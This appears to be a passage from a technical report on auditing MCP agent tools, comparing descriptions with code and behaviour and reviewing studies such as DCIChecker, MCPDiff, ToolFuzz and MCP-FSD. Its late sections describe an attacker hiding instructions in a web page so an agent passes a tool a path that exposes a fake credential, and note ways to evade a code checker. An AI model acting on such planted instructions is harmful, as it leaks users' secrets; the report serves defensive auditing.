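The selection experiments by Wang and colleagues also do not show that repeated names do harm, because the tools had random identifiers instead of their own names. The large effect of the functionality dimension therefore came from its other parts.

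A shared name can even be useful if it works as a convention. Tang and colleagues found 18 tools, on different servers, that send email through Gmail, with names including `send_gmail_message`, `send_via_gmail`, `gmail_send` and `gmail_send_email`. These four names are all different, but they would be no easier for a model to distinguish than four tools called `send_email`.

Li and colleagues examined metadata for 367,174 tools from five registries and found that tools with the same name and similar descriptions often took different arguments. A developer who assumes such tools are interchangeable and swaps one for another could break an agent's instructions or saved examples. An audit that finds a repeated name should therefore compare the schemas as well.

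### Inferring what agents do

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute, uses metadata as evidence about the tools themselves to estimate what agents do. It covers 177,436 tools on 19,388 servers, published between November 2024 and February 2026.

Stein used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to extract tools from each project's README, the introductory page for human visitors, rather than querying the servers or parsing their code. The model copied the original wording where possible. This method is quick and works across languages, but it misses any tool that the README leaves out. Stein also excluded servers whose public text didn't clearly define their tools, so the best-documented projects are probably overrepresented.

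The same model then sorted the tools into three types. Perception tools, such as database queries, read data. Reasoning tools, such as calculators, process it. Action tools change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file, sending a message or clicking a button on a website. The model based each classification on the tool's name, description and schema, along with a summary of the server. People with degrees in machine learning classified samples without seeing the model's answers, and their classifications matched the model's 81 percent of the time.

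To estimate use, Stein weighted the tools by monthly downloads from npm and its Python counterpart, PyPI. The share of action tools rose from 27 to 65 percent over the 16 months. The UK AI Security Institute's *How are AI Agents used?*, a web summary of the study, gives the starting share as 24 percent and does not explain the difference.

Stein had no record of which tools agents called, so "use" here means installation. Only 3,854 of the servers had download figures, and each download counted as one use of every tool on the server. A browser automation server with one tool for reading a page and nine for clicking and typing would therefore add nine action "uses" per download, even if the agent only read pages. Across the whole period, action tools made up 36 percent of published tools but 65 percent of downloads, so a few popular servers strongly influence the result. Stein attributes the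 rise mainly to general-purpose tools such as browser automation.

All of this assumes that the descriptions are true. The weather tool that reports each city to an analytics service would be labelled a perception tool, because its description mentions only a forecast. The 81 percent agreement shows that the model usually read the descriptions as a person would, but it doesn't show that they are true, since the people who checked the labels knew no more about the code than the model did.

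Missing text has a similar effect. Stein's count of servers that can make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. The instructions to the model included an example of a server with almost no documentation, labelled as having no payment function, so the count would tend to miss undocumented payment servers. This is a sensible default for a survey of trends, but a regulator looking for risky tools would want to treat missing documentation as a reason to investigate.

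False descriptions probably don't explain the rise in action tools. Much of the rise comes from software for controlling browsers and computers whose function is well known, and the rise was even steeper among servers published by registered companies, from 21 to 71 percent. The study is weaker evidence about any particular tool, especially an obscure one whose author has a reason to misdescribe it.

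### When false text scores well

Auditors can survey description text without access to the tools' code. They can reliably find missing information by scanning a whole registry for empty descriptions or unexplained arguments, and then ask developers to fill the gaps. They can also find contradictions within the metadata, such as a description that mentions a start date when the schema has no argument for one.

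But a complete description no longer shows that someone who knew the tool wrote it carefully. Stein ran a commercial detector of AI-written text on the READMEs of 197 projects, and it classified 85 as AI-generated. Such detectors make mistakes, but a language model can write a fluent description that covers all six components without running the tool.

Suppose PayPal's four-word description, "Creates PayPal Invoice Link.", were replaced with this invented one: "Creates a draft invoice and returns a link to it. Use this tool when the user wants to bill a customer, not to send money. It never contacts the customer. The `amount` argument is the total in US dollars." The three judges would probably pass the new text on most components, because it has a clear purpose, guidance, a limitation and an explained argument. If the code actually emailed the invoice to the customer straight away, the scores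 would be the same, because the judges never see the code. The false description would still score higher than PayPal's, even though an agent that relied on it might bill a customer before the user had checked the amount.

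## Checking descriptions against source code

Someone who reads a tool's code can catch a false description like the invented one for PayPal's tool if the code contains the step that emails the customer. Reading thousands of tools by hand would take too long, so researchers have built programs that compare the text with the code. Their results suggest that about one in eight tools on public Python servers has metadata that doesn't match its code.

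Such comparisons are older than language-model agents. *iComment* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2007) extracted rules from programmers' comments, such as which lock a caller must hold, and checked whether the code of Linux and three other large projects followed them. The researchers found 60 mismatches and judged 33 to be bugs in the code and 27 to be wrong comments, though 38.8 percent of the program's reports were false alarms. *WHYPER* (Pandita, Xiao and colleagues, 2013) looked for sentences in an Android app's store description that explained why it needed a permission, such as access to the microphone. On 581 apps, it had a precision of 82.8 percent and a recall of 81.5 percent, but it didn't examine the apps' code. *Checking App Behavior Against App Descriptions* (Gorla, Tavecchia and colleagues, 2014) grouped 22,521 apps by the topics of their descriptions, then examined their code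 and flagged any app that used sensitive functions unusual for its group. One flagged app, a guide to London restaurants, sent the user's location and details of the phone to an advertising service that its description didn't mention.

### Seven kinds of inconsistency

Shi and colleagues represent a tool as a pair $T = (D, C)$. $C$ is the code, and $D$ is everything the model reads about the tool, including its name and schema, all of which they call the description. They define description-code inconsistency (DCI) as follows:

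$$\mathrm{DCI}(T) := (\Phi_{\text{claim}} \neq \Phi_{\text{act}}) \lor (\Psi_{\text{act}} \nsubseteq \Psi_{\text{claim}})$$

Here $\Phi$ stands for the tool's functions and $\Psi$ for its effects on its surroundings, both as claimed in the metadata and as carried out by the code. A tool is inconsistent if its functions differ from the claimed ones, or if it has an effect that the metadata doesn't disclose. A claimed function that is missing from the code therefore counts as an inconsistency, but a warning about an effect that never occurs does not.

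Shi and colleagues divide inconsistencies into seven subtypes and illustrate them with a tool for finding files. The first four concern functions and the last three concern side effects.

| Subtype | Description | What the code does |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared functionality | "Search local files by name." | Also searches cloud storage and adds the matches |
| Overclaimed functionality | "Search local and cloud files by name." | Searches only local files |
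| Misclaimed functionality | "Search local files by name." | Deletes the named file |
| Ambiguous functionality | "Process local files." | Searches local files by name |
| Resource overconsumption | "Search local files by name." | Builds an index of the whole disk first |
| State mutation | "Search local files by name." | Changes the folder's permissions so that every user can alter its contents, then searches |
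| Data leakage | "Search local files by name." | Searches, then uploads the query to a remote server |

The categories don't have clear boundaries. A tool that searches cloud storage has to send the file name to another computer, so the tool in the first row could also count as data leakage. Ambiguity fits the definition least well, because "Process local files" is a true but unhelpful description of a search tool, and an auditor could spot the problem without seeing any code. Resource use counts as excessive only above a threshold, but Shi and colleagues don't set one, so the model doing the checking has to apply its own.

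### From a repository to a verdict

DCIChecker, the program that Shi and colleagues built, reads a server's code without running it. For the file search tool that uploads its query, it would work like this:

1. **Find the tool.** DCIChecker scans the Python files for four common ways of registering a tool, including the `@mcp.tool()` line. It saves the tool's name, schema and description and notes which function runs when an agent calls it.
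2. **Gather the code.** That function may contain only a few lines that call other functions. DCIChecker follows these calls through the project to a depth of three, which here brings in the code of `search_local` and `upload_query`. It skips routine libraries, such as those for arithmetic and dates. It also makes a separate list of sensitive operations, such as network requests and file deletions, with any fixed arguments. If the code contains the upload address, the model will see it.
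3. **Ask whether text and code agree.** DCIChecker gives this material to Claude Sonnet 4.5, with instructions to look for faithful descriptions and ignore matters of style. The model scores consistency from 0 to 100, with anything above 50 counting as consistent. If it finds a mismatch, it names the subtype.
4. **Ask the opposite question.** In a separate request, the same model gets the same material but has to look for any evidence that the code departs from the description or goes beyond it.
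5. **Settle disagreements.** If both answers give the same label, including the subtype, DCIChecker accepts it. Otherwise, a third request presents both explanations and asks for a final decision. The instructions tell the model to examine the code and description for itself first, and then to consider whether the alleged mismatch is significant or "a trivial nitpick".

Shi and colleagues chose a depth of three after measuring 9,975 tools. The project code ended at the first layer for 63.3 percent of these tools and at the second for another 21.2 percent. The other 1,537 reached the limit. At that depth, only 4.7 percent of calls led to more of the project's own code, which the researchers take as a sign that little is missing. However, that is 1,672 calls, an average of more than one per tool that reached the limit, so DCIChecker may have read incomplete code for several hundred tools. It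 also never follows calls into external libraries, which made up 43.3 percent of the calls at the limit.

### Why the checker asks twice

Shi and colleagues tested each question alone on 400 real pairs of description and code. They also used 560 artificial pairs. A language model, supervised by humans, had altered half of these to create a mismatch.

| Method | Precision, real pairs | Recall, real pairs | Precision, artificial pairs | Recall, artificial pairs |
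|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question only | 95.88% | 47.21% | 99.23% | 91.79% |
| Reverse question only | 78.80% | 100.00% | 78.31% | 99.29% |
| Both, with arbitration | 96.00% | 97.46% | 98.50% | 93.93% |

Claude missed more than half of the real mismatches when it looked for agreement between the description and the code. Looking for disagreement let it find them all, but it also flagged many accurate descriptions. Testing only on artificial pairs would have hidden the first problem, because Claude found over 90 percent of those mismatches even when it looked for agreement.

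Artificial test cases can also mislead in the other direction. *DocPrism* (Xu, Wahab et al., 2025) tested C4RLLaMA, an earlier program for checking code documentation. Its precision was 0.83 on a standard test set whose inconsistent examples pair old documentation with newer code, but only 0.08 on documentation and code that developers had published together.

On the real pairs, the two questions led to different answers in 153 of 400 cases. The published figures imply that arbitration settled 144 of these correctly. They also imply that the reverse question had found all five mismatches the full system missed, and that arbitration then dismissed them. The figures for the artificial pairs are inconsistent, because the two questions must have led to different answers at least 96 times, but the paper reports only 75 arbitrations.

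Language models also tend to find fault with documentation outside MCP tools. When Xu and colleagues used ordinary prompts to check 1,991 documented functions from 20 software projects, GPT-4.1 flagged 82 to 91 percent of them, depending on the programming language. Code nearly always contains details that its documentation omits, and the model reported these as inconsistencies. Their tool, DocPrism, therefore has the model classify each discrepancy and discards the omissions, which reduced the share of flagged functions to between 14 and 19 percent. The researchers confirmed real errors in 11 percent of all the functions, a figure they consider a minimum.

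Discarding omissions makes sense for documentation that programmers read, but it would be a poor rule for agent tools, because a description might omit that the tool uploads data. DCIChecker keeps omissions and uses arbitration to separate important ones from trivial ones. Its results therefore depend partly on which omissions Claude Sonnet 4.5 classifies as trivial, and a different model or a slightly different instruction might give a different count.

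Newer models may be less sensitive to wording. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, had six recent models judge whether short programs met their requirements. The models wrongly rejected 3.7 percent of correct programs when asked only for a verdict, and 5.9 percent when also asked to explain and fix any fault. An earlier study with older models found a larger increase. But Farrag changed what the models had to produce, not whether they looked for agreement or disagreement, so the result doesn't show that DCIChecker would now need only one question.

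### How many tools are inconsistent

DCIChecker flagged 1,907 of the 17,030 tools that had a description, or 11.2 percent. The paper's headline figure of 9.93 percent is lower because its denominator also includes tools with no description. Of the 2,214 servers, 775 (35 percent) had at least one flagged tool.

Overclaimed functionality was the most common subtype, at 35.4 percent of the flagged tools. Shi and colleagues suggest that many descriptions advertise features that the developer planned but never built. The four function subtypes together made up 75.2 percent. Undeclared side effects, which matter most for security, made up the other 24.8 percent, or about 470 tools, just under 3 percent of the tools checked. The study counts each tool only under its main subtype, so some tools in the function subtypes probably have undeclared side effects too.

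The ranking of subtypes may not hold elsewhere. In the survey by Wang and colleagues, undeclared behaviour was more common than described behaviour that didn't exist. The two studies used different models, categories and servers, so it's hard to say which ranking is more accurate.

The flagged tools were concentrated on a few servers, with 183 servers that had three or more accounting for 60.3 percent of the total. Some of this is expected because a server with many tools has more chances to get one wrong, and Shi and colleagues don't adjust for the number of tools. They also found that on servers with more than one flagged tool, 66 percent of the flagged tools belonged to that server's most common subtype. This is weaker evidence of a pattern than it may seem, because on a server with two flagged tools the share is always at least half. It still seems sensible for an auditor with limited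 time to check the rest of a server after finding one bad description.

### Correcting for the audited sample

The accuracy figures for real pairs come from a sample of 200 tools that DCIChecker had flagged and 200 that it had passed. Two of the researchers reviewed each pair independently, and a third settled disagreements. They found 8 false positives among the flagged tools and 5 missed mismatches among the passed ones. DCIChecker therefore caught 192 of the 197 real mismatches in the sample, which gives the reported recall of 97.46 percent.

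That figure doesn't apply to the whole dataset. DCIChecker had flagged half of the sample but only 11 percent of all the tools. Each flagged tool in the sample therefore represents fewer than 10 others, while each unflagged one represents about 76, so the five misses should count for much more than they do in the paper. Shi and colleagues don't make this correction, and the calculation here is this report's own:

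$$\text{correctly flagged} \approx 1{,}907 \times \frac{192}{200} \approx 1{,}831$$

$$\text{missed} \approx 15{,}123 \times \frac{5}{200} \approx 378$$

$$\text{recall} \approx \frac{1{,}831}{1{,}831 + 378} \approx 83\%$$

$$\text{prevalence} \approx \frac{1{,}831 + 378}{17{,}030} \approx 13\%$$

Precision stays at 96 percent because it concerns only the flagged tools, so few of DCIChecker's warnings are false alarms. However, it probably misses about one mismatch in six, so a tool it doesn't flag may still have a bad description.

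Five misses are too few to fix these numbers precisely. A 95 percent confidence interval for the share of unflagged tools with a mismatch runs from 0.8 to 5.7 percent, which gives the following range:

| Share of unflagged tools with a mismatch | Missed tools | Recall | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% (lower limit) | About 120 | 94% | 11.5% |
| 2.5% (as observed) | About 380 | 83% | 13% |
| 5.7% (upper limit) | About 870 | 68% | 16% |

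If the reviewers had changed their verdict on a single unflagged tool, the recall estimate would have moved by about three points. Such changes are quite possible, since Farrag found defects in 79 programs that had already passed an audit of their labels. Reviewing more unflagged tools would be the easiest way to narrow the interval for recall. With 1,000 of them and the same rate of misses, it would shrink to roughly 77 to 88 percent.

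The same correction makes arbitration look more valuable than it does in the paper. The reverse question, used alone on all 17,030 tools, would flag about 5,700, a third of them, and its precision would fall from 79 to about 39 percent. The direct question's recall would fall from 47 to about 40 percent.

### Scoring whole servers

An earlier study covered more servers and programming languages but used a looser comparison. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t believe everything you read*, applied a program called MCPDiff to 10,240 servers from three marketplaces. (A different Li led the experiment on which metadata fields affect tool choice.)

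MCPDiff first parses the code and maps which functions call which others. It then traces the chain of calls from each function that no other function calls. A language model lists the features that each chain implements and the features described in the project's README and manifest, a file of basic facts about the project. Finally, MCPDiff converts both lists into numerical vectors, which are close together when texts have similar meanings, and uses them to calculate how much of what the code does also appears in the description.

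| Match level | Share of features that match | Servers | Percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | All | 5,303 | 51.8% |
| Mostly | 80 to 100% | 3,544 | 34.6% |
| Partial | 40 to 80% | 1,079 | 10.5% |
| Rare | Under 40% | 314 | 3.1% |

Li and colleagues count the last two levels, about 13 percent of servers, as substantial mismatches. The agreement with DCIChecker's corrected figure of 13 percent is a coincidence, because DCIChecker's figure is a share of tools and the two programs count different things.

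MCPDiff deliberately ignores overclaiming because Li and colleagues were looking for concealed functions. It therefore leaves out the most common subtype in the DCIChecker study. It also compares the code with text written for human visitors, such as the README, instead of the tool descriptions that a model receives. A server could therefore score well or badly depending on how thorough its README is, regardless of whether its tool descriptions are accurate.

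Some of the code MCPDiff examines may not belong to any tool. In a project called mcpx-py, it found an undocumented function, `killtree`, that can stop any process on the machine. This would be alarming in a tool, but Li and colleagues don't establish that an agent could call `killtree`.

The match levels also reflect severity poorly. If a server has 20 features and its README omits only the one that places financial trades, the server scores 95 percent and counts as "mostly" matching. If the README instead omitted ten harmless features, the server would score 50 percent. Li and colleagues report no human check of MCPDiff's results, so its error rate is unknown.

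Popular servers did worse than little-known ones. About a quarter of the 105 servers with at least 1,000 GitHub stars fell into the two lowest levels, compared with 13.6 percent of those with fewer than ten stars. This may be because popular projects contain more code than their READMEs can cover. Li and colleagues point out that none of the 19 servers with over 10,000 stars were in the lowest level, but at the overall rate one would expect fewer than one in a group that small.

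Shi and colleagues compared DCIChecker with MCPDiff, which they reconstructed because no runnable version was available. On artificial pairs, the reconstruction caught 38 of 40 data leaks but only 11 of 40 overclaims and 3 of 40 ambiguous descriptions, much as MCPDiff's design would suggest. DCIChecker caught at least 38 of 40 in every subtype except ambiguity, where it caught 26.

On real pairs, MCPDiff found 90 of the 197 mismatches and DCIChecker found 192, but this comparison favours DCIChecker. The researchers drew the sample from DCIChecker's results, so 192 of the mismatches were in the sample because DCIChecker had already flagged them. A fair test would use a random sample of tools that people had labelled without using either program.

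### What the code leaves out

DCIChecker analyzes only Python code, the language of nearly 40 percent of working MCP servers. Its 17,030 description-code pairs amount to about 1.3 percent of the tools that Tang and colleagues later collected across seven languages. The mismatch rate could be higher or lower among the other tools.

Extending the method to other languages would take some work. *Unsafe by Flow* (2026) manually analysed 100 Python projects and 100 in JavaScript or TypeScript, and reports that developers register tools in too many ways for existing analysis software to recognise reliably. In *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026), a program that read the code of deliberately vulnerable servers flagged both of the Python servers but missed all seven in JavaScript.

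DCIChecker and MCPDiff also need public source code. Even when the source is public, the installed copy may differ from it, as the malicious npm package differed from Postmark's official server on GitHub.

Some behaviour is determined only when the code runs. If a program builds a web address from a setting or an earlier result, DCIChecker replaces the address with a placeholder, so the model can't identify where the data will go. Shi and colleagues also didn't test code written to deceive the checker. A developer who knew about the depth limit could put an upload one level below it, or inside an external library.

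The most basic limit of checking source code is that many tools hand most of their work to a remote service. Of the 7,562 sensitive operations that DCIChecker listed, 3,606 were network calls. The code shows that data leaves the machine and often where it goes, but not what happens to it afterwards. For example, an invoice tool's code might contain only a request to PayPal to create an invoice, while whether the customer gets an email depends on PayPal's servers. To find out, an auditor would have to create a test invoice and see whether an email arrived.

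## Running tools to test whether they do what they say

When a tool's code doesn't answer a question about its behaviour, an auditor can often answer it by calling the tool in a controlled setting and recording what happens. A single observation can prove a description false, but only if the auditor has a definite expected result to compare it with, which many descriptions don't provide. Successful calls can't prove that a description is complete, no matter how many the auditor makes.

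### The steps of a behavioural test

A behavioural test has five steps:

1. Turn the metadata into claims that a test could contradict. Some are explicit, such as a limit of 100 results. Single words can imply others: "local" suggests that data stays on the machine, and "read-only" suggests that the tool changes nothing.
2. Put a different random string, or marker, in each file, argument and setting the tool could read. If a marker turns up somewhere unexpected, the auditor knows where it came from.
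3. Run the tool on an isolated machine with no real data, and record its output, its network traffic and every change to the files.
4. Compare the record with each claim and decide whether the claim held, failed or couldn't be tested.
5. Repeat with different inputs and settings, because a tool may behave differently with a large file or an invalid argument.

Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, used a similar procedure on simulated tools from benchmarks that test agents. One tool, `refuel_data`, adds data to a customer's phone plan. Its documentation includes the condition "Line status must be Active", which the researchers turned into a claim a program could check. The program found a suspended line, requested 40 GB for it and compared the database before and after the call. The tool raised no error, added the data and created a draft bill for $80.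 The code contained a check of the line's status, but it was disabled.

The program compared stored data because a tool's reply can be wrong. In MedAgentBench, a simulated medical records system, the agent receives a message that its request to change a record was "accepted and executed successfully", but no record changes. The designers chose this simplification and documented it in their paper, which the agent never sees.

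The record of file changes should cover attributes such as permissions as well as contents. Shi and colleagues found a tool described as "Save the generated server code to a file" that also changes the file's permissions to make it executable. An auditor who compared only the contents would miss this.

### A PDF converter that uploads the file

Shi and colleagues also found a tool with the description "Convert local PDF file to Markdown using OCR." OCR, or optical character recognition, turns an image of a page into text, and Markdown is a simple text format. The tool's code sends the PDF to an outside service. Based on the code, they classified this as both overclaimed functionality and data leakage.

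Before running the same tool to test it, an auditor would have to decide what "local" means. It could mean that the conversion happens on the user's machine, or only that the PDF starts there. The second reading makes the sentence true, but the description still doesn't mention that the file leaves the machine. The auditor should therefore test separately whether the document stays on the machine and whether the conversion happens there.

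The test PDF should contain a scanned page, because the tool might not need OCR for a PDF with ordinary text. The page image shows one marker, and the file's raw bytes contain another that a program can search for in network traffic. Most traffic is encrypted, so the auditor routes it through a proxy, which can decrypt and record it if the tool accepts the proxy's certificate. If the outside service requires an access key, the auditor also needs a test account.

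| Observation | What follows |
|---|---|
| The raw marker appears in data sent to an outside host | The document left the machine, so the description omits a data transfer, whatever "local" means |
| The text of the scanned page appears in the service's reply | The conversion happened elsewhere |
| The tool sends encrypted data about as large as the PDF | An upload is likely, especially if a larger PDF produces a larger transfer |
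| The tool makes only a small connection | Open: it could be a licence check or a usage report |
| The tool fails when the network is blocked | Open: it needs the network, but perhaps only to download OCR software |
| The tool reports a missing access key | Open: the test may have stopped before the upload |
| The tool returns correct Markdown and makes no connection | Both claims held for this file and these settings |

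Some uploads match the tool's description. Shi and colleagues also examined a tool described as "Sends document to Unstructured and returns the text content." Unstructured is an outside service, so the user should expect the upload. The undisclosed effect is that the tool also saves a file of intermediate results on the user's machine.

### Looking for errors and inconsistent answers

*ToolFuzz* (Milev, Balunović and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an agent can use a tool correctly from its documentation. The program, also called ToolFuzz, looks for requests that crash a tool or lead to a wrong answer.

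To find crashes, ToolFuzz first analyses the tool's code to learn the format of its arguments and generates many values that fit. When a value causes an error, a language model checks whether the documentation allows that value and, if so, writes a user request that would lead an agent to use it. ToolFuzz then gives the request to an agent and counts a failure only if the agent's call also crashes. In the paper's example, a map search tool rejects queries of 100 characters or more, a limit that its documentation doesn't mention. ToolFuzz exposed the limit with a request to locate a long list of addresses.

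Wrong answers are harder to detect because ToolFuzz has no answer key. It has a language model write the same request in several ways, such as "Find grocery store near San Jose" and "Find supermarket near SJ USA". It flags the requests only if all three of these checks fail:

- The agent sends the tool the same arguments for each version.
- The tool returns the same output each time.
- The agent's answer resembles the one that a language model gives without the tool.

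In the map example, only the "supermarket" version returned any shops. The documentation gave the agent no reason to prefer that word.

The researchers tested 32 tools from LangChain, a popular library for building agents, and 35 tools of their own. They used 33 of their own to test for crashes and the other two to test for wrong answers. The agents ran on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, both old models. For comparison, they asked a language model to write test requests directly, with or without access to the tool's code. The table gives the results for wrong answers.

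| Method | Requests tried | Requests flagged | Confirmed wrong answers | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model sees documentation | 7,308 | 124 | 11 | 113 |
| Model sees documentation and code | 9,701 | 178 | 15 | 163 |
| ToolFuzz | 2,521 | 1,156 | 622 | 534 |

ToolFuzz found far more wrong answers than the simpler methods, but 46 percent of its warnings were false alarms. Each confirmed case is one request, not a separate fault, so one badly documented argument could account for dozens of cases. The researchers confirmed cases by checking whether the answer fitted the request, which doesn't show whether the documentation or the agent was at fault. For crashes, ToolFuzz found 41 distinct errors, about the same as the simpler methods (38 and 42), but used a sixth to a ninth as many requests.

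In one case, the researchers confirmed the cause of an error by changing the tool's documentation. An agent with a tool for searching PubMed, a database of medical research, had to find papers from 2020 on cancer and RNA technology. It put "2020" among the search words and got a paper from September 2024. PubMed accepts date ranges in a special format, but the documentation didn't mention it. Once the researchers added it to the documentation, the agent used the format and got a paper from November 2020.

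ToolFuzz takes the expected answer from a language model's general knowledge. This can work for shops in San Jose, but that knowledge doesn't cover what a company's private database should return. ToolFuzz also only checks for errors and incorrect answers, so the PDF converter would pass if its Markdown was correct.

### Looking for planted strings in the output

*MCP-SandboxScan* (Tan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) presents SandScope, a program that tests whether private data reaches the text a model reads. SandScope plants markers in environment variables, files and arguments, then calls the tool and searches its reply for the markers, either as planted or in a few simple encodings such as base64.

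SandScope can run some tools in WebAssembly, an environment that gives a program access only to chosen files and settings. It runs other MCP servers as ordinary programs, which need a separate sandbox. On 30 small programs that the researchers had labelled in advance, it found 16 of 18 problems and raised no false alarms. The two programs it missed imitated malware that contacts its controller, but their output showed no evidence of this.

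The researchers then tried SandScope on 100 popular MCP projects. It could call tools in only 35 of them, mostly because the others failed to build or start. In a second round, it generated arguments from the tools' schemas and ran 33 of the 35 again. Markers appeared in the replies of 12 of them.

These 12 results don't show that the descriptions were false. One tool was meant to inspect the environment, and it returned a value from it. Another repeated its argument in an error message. The echo tool that returns `SECRET_KEY` would produce the same kind of evidence if SandScope had planted a marker in that variable. To tell a leak from normal behaviour, the auditor has to compare the result with the description.

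SandScope makes a more direct comparison for network use. It classifies each project's tools from their metadata and checks whether a test run produced any sign of network activity.

| | Network activity observed | No network activity observed |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata suggests network use | 5 projects | 14 projects |
| Metadata doesn't suggest network use | 4 projects | 10 projects |

The four projects in the lower left are the ones to investigate first. In one of them, a configuration tool tried to contact an outside host, although nothing in its metadata indicated network use. Tan and colleagues point out that such cases may also reflect classification mistakes. For the 14 projects in the upper right, the test may not have triggered the network use, so they aren't evidence of false descriptions.

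The comparison is too coarse to catch the weather tool that reports each city to an analytics service. A forecast tool needs the network, so SandScope would count its traffic as confirmation. An auditor would have to list the destinations and check which ones the forecast requires.

For safety, SandScope avoids tools whose names or descriptions suggest that they delete, write or install something. This filter relies on the text that the auditor is trying to check. A tool described as searching for files that instead deletes them would pass the filter, so the sandbox is still necessary.

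### Looking for file access beyond the task

Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *My Credentials, Please*, studied whether an attacker can get an ordinary tool to reveal files it has no reason to read. The attacker might hide instructions in a web page, for example, so that an agent passes the tool a dangerous file path. The tool fails if

$$\text{Reach}(t) \nsubseteq B(t; d)$$

where $\text{Reach}(t)$ is all the reading and writing of files that such arguments can cause, and $B(t; d)$ is the access justified by the tool's metadata and by how the user has set it up.

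Developers rarely write down $B$, so the researchers' program, MCP-FSD, has to infer it. A language model drafts a policy from the tool's launch settings, schema and description. MCP-FSD then adds the files that the code appears to need, places a fake credential outside the permitted area and makes three tests:

1. A malicious call without a sandbox must return the fake credential.
2. An ordinary call must work in a sandbox that enforces the policy.
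3. The malicious call must not return the credential in the same sandbox.

One of the tools tested was `git_add`, which adds files to the next saved version of a project. It is part of Anthropic's server for Git, a system that tracks changes to files. In an older release, a path containing `../` could make the tool add a file from outside the project, and a second tool, `git_diff_staged`, would then show the file's contents. MCP-FSD obtained the fake credential this way, and the sandbox blocked the attempt without disrupting an ordinary call. Anthropic's server no longer has the flaw.

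The researchers started with 21,097 listings from nine registries, but many servers were unsuitable for local testing or didn't start. They classified 4,806 servers, and an analysis of the source code flagged 2,818 for possible problems. Running selected tools confirmed 150 cases, 136 of them because the exact text of the fake credential appeared in the tool's reply. The paper doesn't report how many candidates the researchers ran, so a failure rate can't be calculated from the 150 cases.

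These cases show that the tools revealed files outside the inferred policies, but Huang and colleagues did not measure how accurate the policies were. If a policy is too strict, MCP-FSD may treat legitimate access as a fault. A policy may also be too permissive, because MCP-FSD adds files that the code uses. If the code always reads a private file that the description doesn't mention, the policy could allow it.

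### Deciding what counts as correct

Shi and colleagues found a tool with the description "Process some data" that only inserts a number and a name into a fixed sentence. An auditor can record everything this tool does and find nothing that contradicts its description, because almost any behaviour counts as processing data.

A single vague word can cause the same problem. The description of another tool on their list is "Execute SQL queries safely on the salaries database", but its code runs any query and saves the changes. If "safely" means that the tool can't alter salaries, one successful change to a test database refutes the description. However, the tool's author could answer that "safely" referred to how it handles errors or closes connections.

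Bellibatlu and colleagues accept a simplified or limited tool if text that the agent can see discloses the limitation, whatever the developer intended. A comment in the code doesn't count, because the agent never reads it. The developer can therefore fix a mismatch by changing either the code or the text the agent sees.

Someone still has to interpret the documentation. One of the researchers' tools suspends a customer's phone line and requires a reason, which it writes to a log but not to the customer's record. The researchers left the case undecided because they could not establish whether the documentation promised more than a log entry.

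General security rules can supply expectations that a tool's description leaves out. *ToFu* (Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues, 2026) has 74 checks, such as whether a tool stays within its workspace. For many of them, a language model uses the tool's metadata to decide whether the check applies. *ToFu* tested tools on 273 MCP servers and produced 508 warnings. The researchers rejected 103 after manual review and merged 152 duplicates, which left 253 bugs.

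Whether an action is a fault depends on what the tool is for. One server lets an agent run AppleScript, a language for controlling a Mac. One testing program reported a successful attack after the server's tool ran a script that read a system file. ToFu called the same tool more than 2,000 times and raised no warning, because the tool is meant to run scripts. When Ananto and colleagues applied all 74 checks to every tool, over 90 percent of the reports on newly flagged tools were false.

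Relying on the description also gives developers an incentive to be vague. If the PDF converter's description were "Handles PDF files using suitable services", an upload would no longer contradict it, although the user would know less. An auditor should therefore report any claim too vague to test as a problem with the description, and ask the developer to make it more precise.

Sometimes the auditor can check a relation between two calls without knowing the correct answer to either. For example, a search limited to March should not return more documents than the same search for the whole year. *Localizing Post-Wire Semantic Changes in MCP Agent Frameworks* (2026) uses this approach to test software that passes tool results to models. Bellibatlu and colleagues check whether changing an argument changes the stored data, and they found a car rental tool that repeats the return time in its success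 message but never saves it. Such checks can catch wrong results, but they wouldn't reveal that the PDF converter uploads files.

### Accounts, real services and remote servers

Many tools do nothing useful without an account. Ananto and colleagues called all 123 tools on a server for Sitecore, a system for managing websites, but only one succeeded because the others failed at login. Milev and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing only the 32 of 96 LangChain tools that needed no access keys. The published results therefore provide less evidence about tools that need an account, including many that send messages or spend money.

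A test run with working credentials can have real consequences, such as a trade on an exchange or an email to a customer. The auditor should use accounts that hold no real money and send mail only to addresses they control.

A simulated service is safer, but it shows only what the tool sends. A fake PayPal server could record the request to create an invoice, but the auditor still wouldn't know whether the real PayPal emails the customer.

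Tools need to be tested in an isolated environment even when they look harmless. In tests by Ananto and colleagues, four servers affected the machine running the tests. One deleted files outside its workspace, and another closed terminal sessions it hadn't opened.

If a server runs on its owner's computers, the auditor usually sees only its replies. The auditor can test a local copy of the code, but the running server may behave differently. *Exposed by Design* (2026) points out that it may be a different version, or its operator may have changed the settings or added other software around it. A remote PDF converter, for example, needs the user's file to do its job, and the auditor can't see whether the operator passes the file on to another company. The auditor could put a unique web link in the PDF and watch for visits, but the operator may have shared the file even if nobody follows the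 link.

Replies can still provide some evidence, such as whether a tool accepts an argument it should reject. Of ToFu's 508 warnings, 182 rested on this kind of inference rather than on an observed dangerous operation or unsafe output. This evidence is weaker because a tool may accept a dangerous file path and then ignore it.

### Why a clean test isn't proof

In the notation of Shi and colleagues, a description discloses all of a tool's side effects if $\Psi_{\text{act}} \subseteq \Psi_{\text{claim}}$, meaning that every effect the code can have is among the effects in the metadata. A test reveals only some of the actual effects:

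$$\Psi_{\text{test}} \subseteq \Psi_{\text{act}}$$

One observed effect missing from $\Psi_{\text{claim}}$ proves the description incomplete. Even if every observed effect appears in the description, the tool may have others that the test didn't trigger or record.

More calls help if the hidden effect occurs at random. Suppose a tool uploads its input on an average of one call in 50. The chance that 100 independent calls all miss the upload is

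$$(1 - 0.02)^{100} \approx 13\%$$

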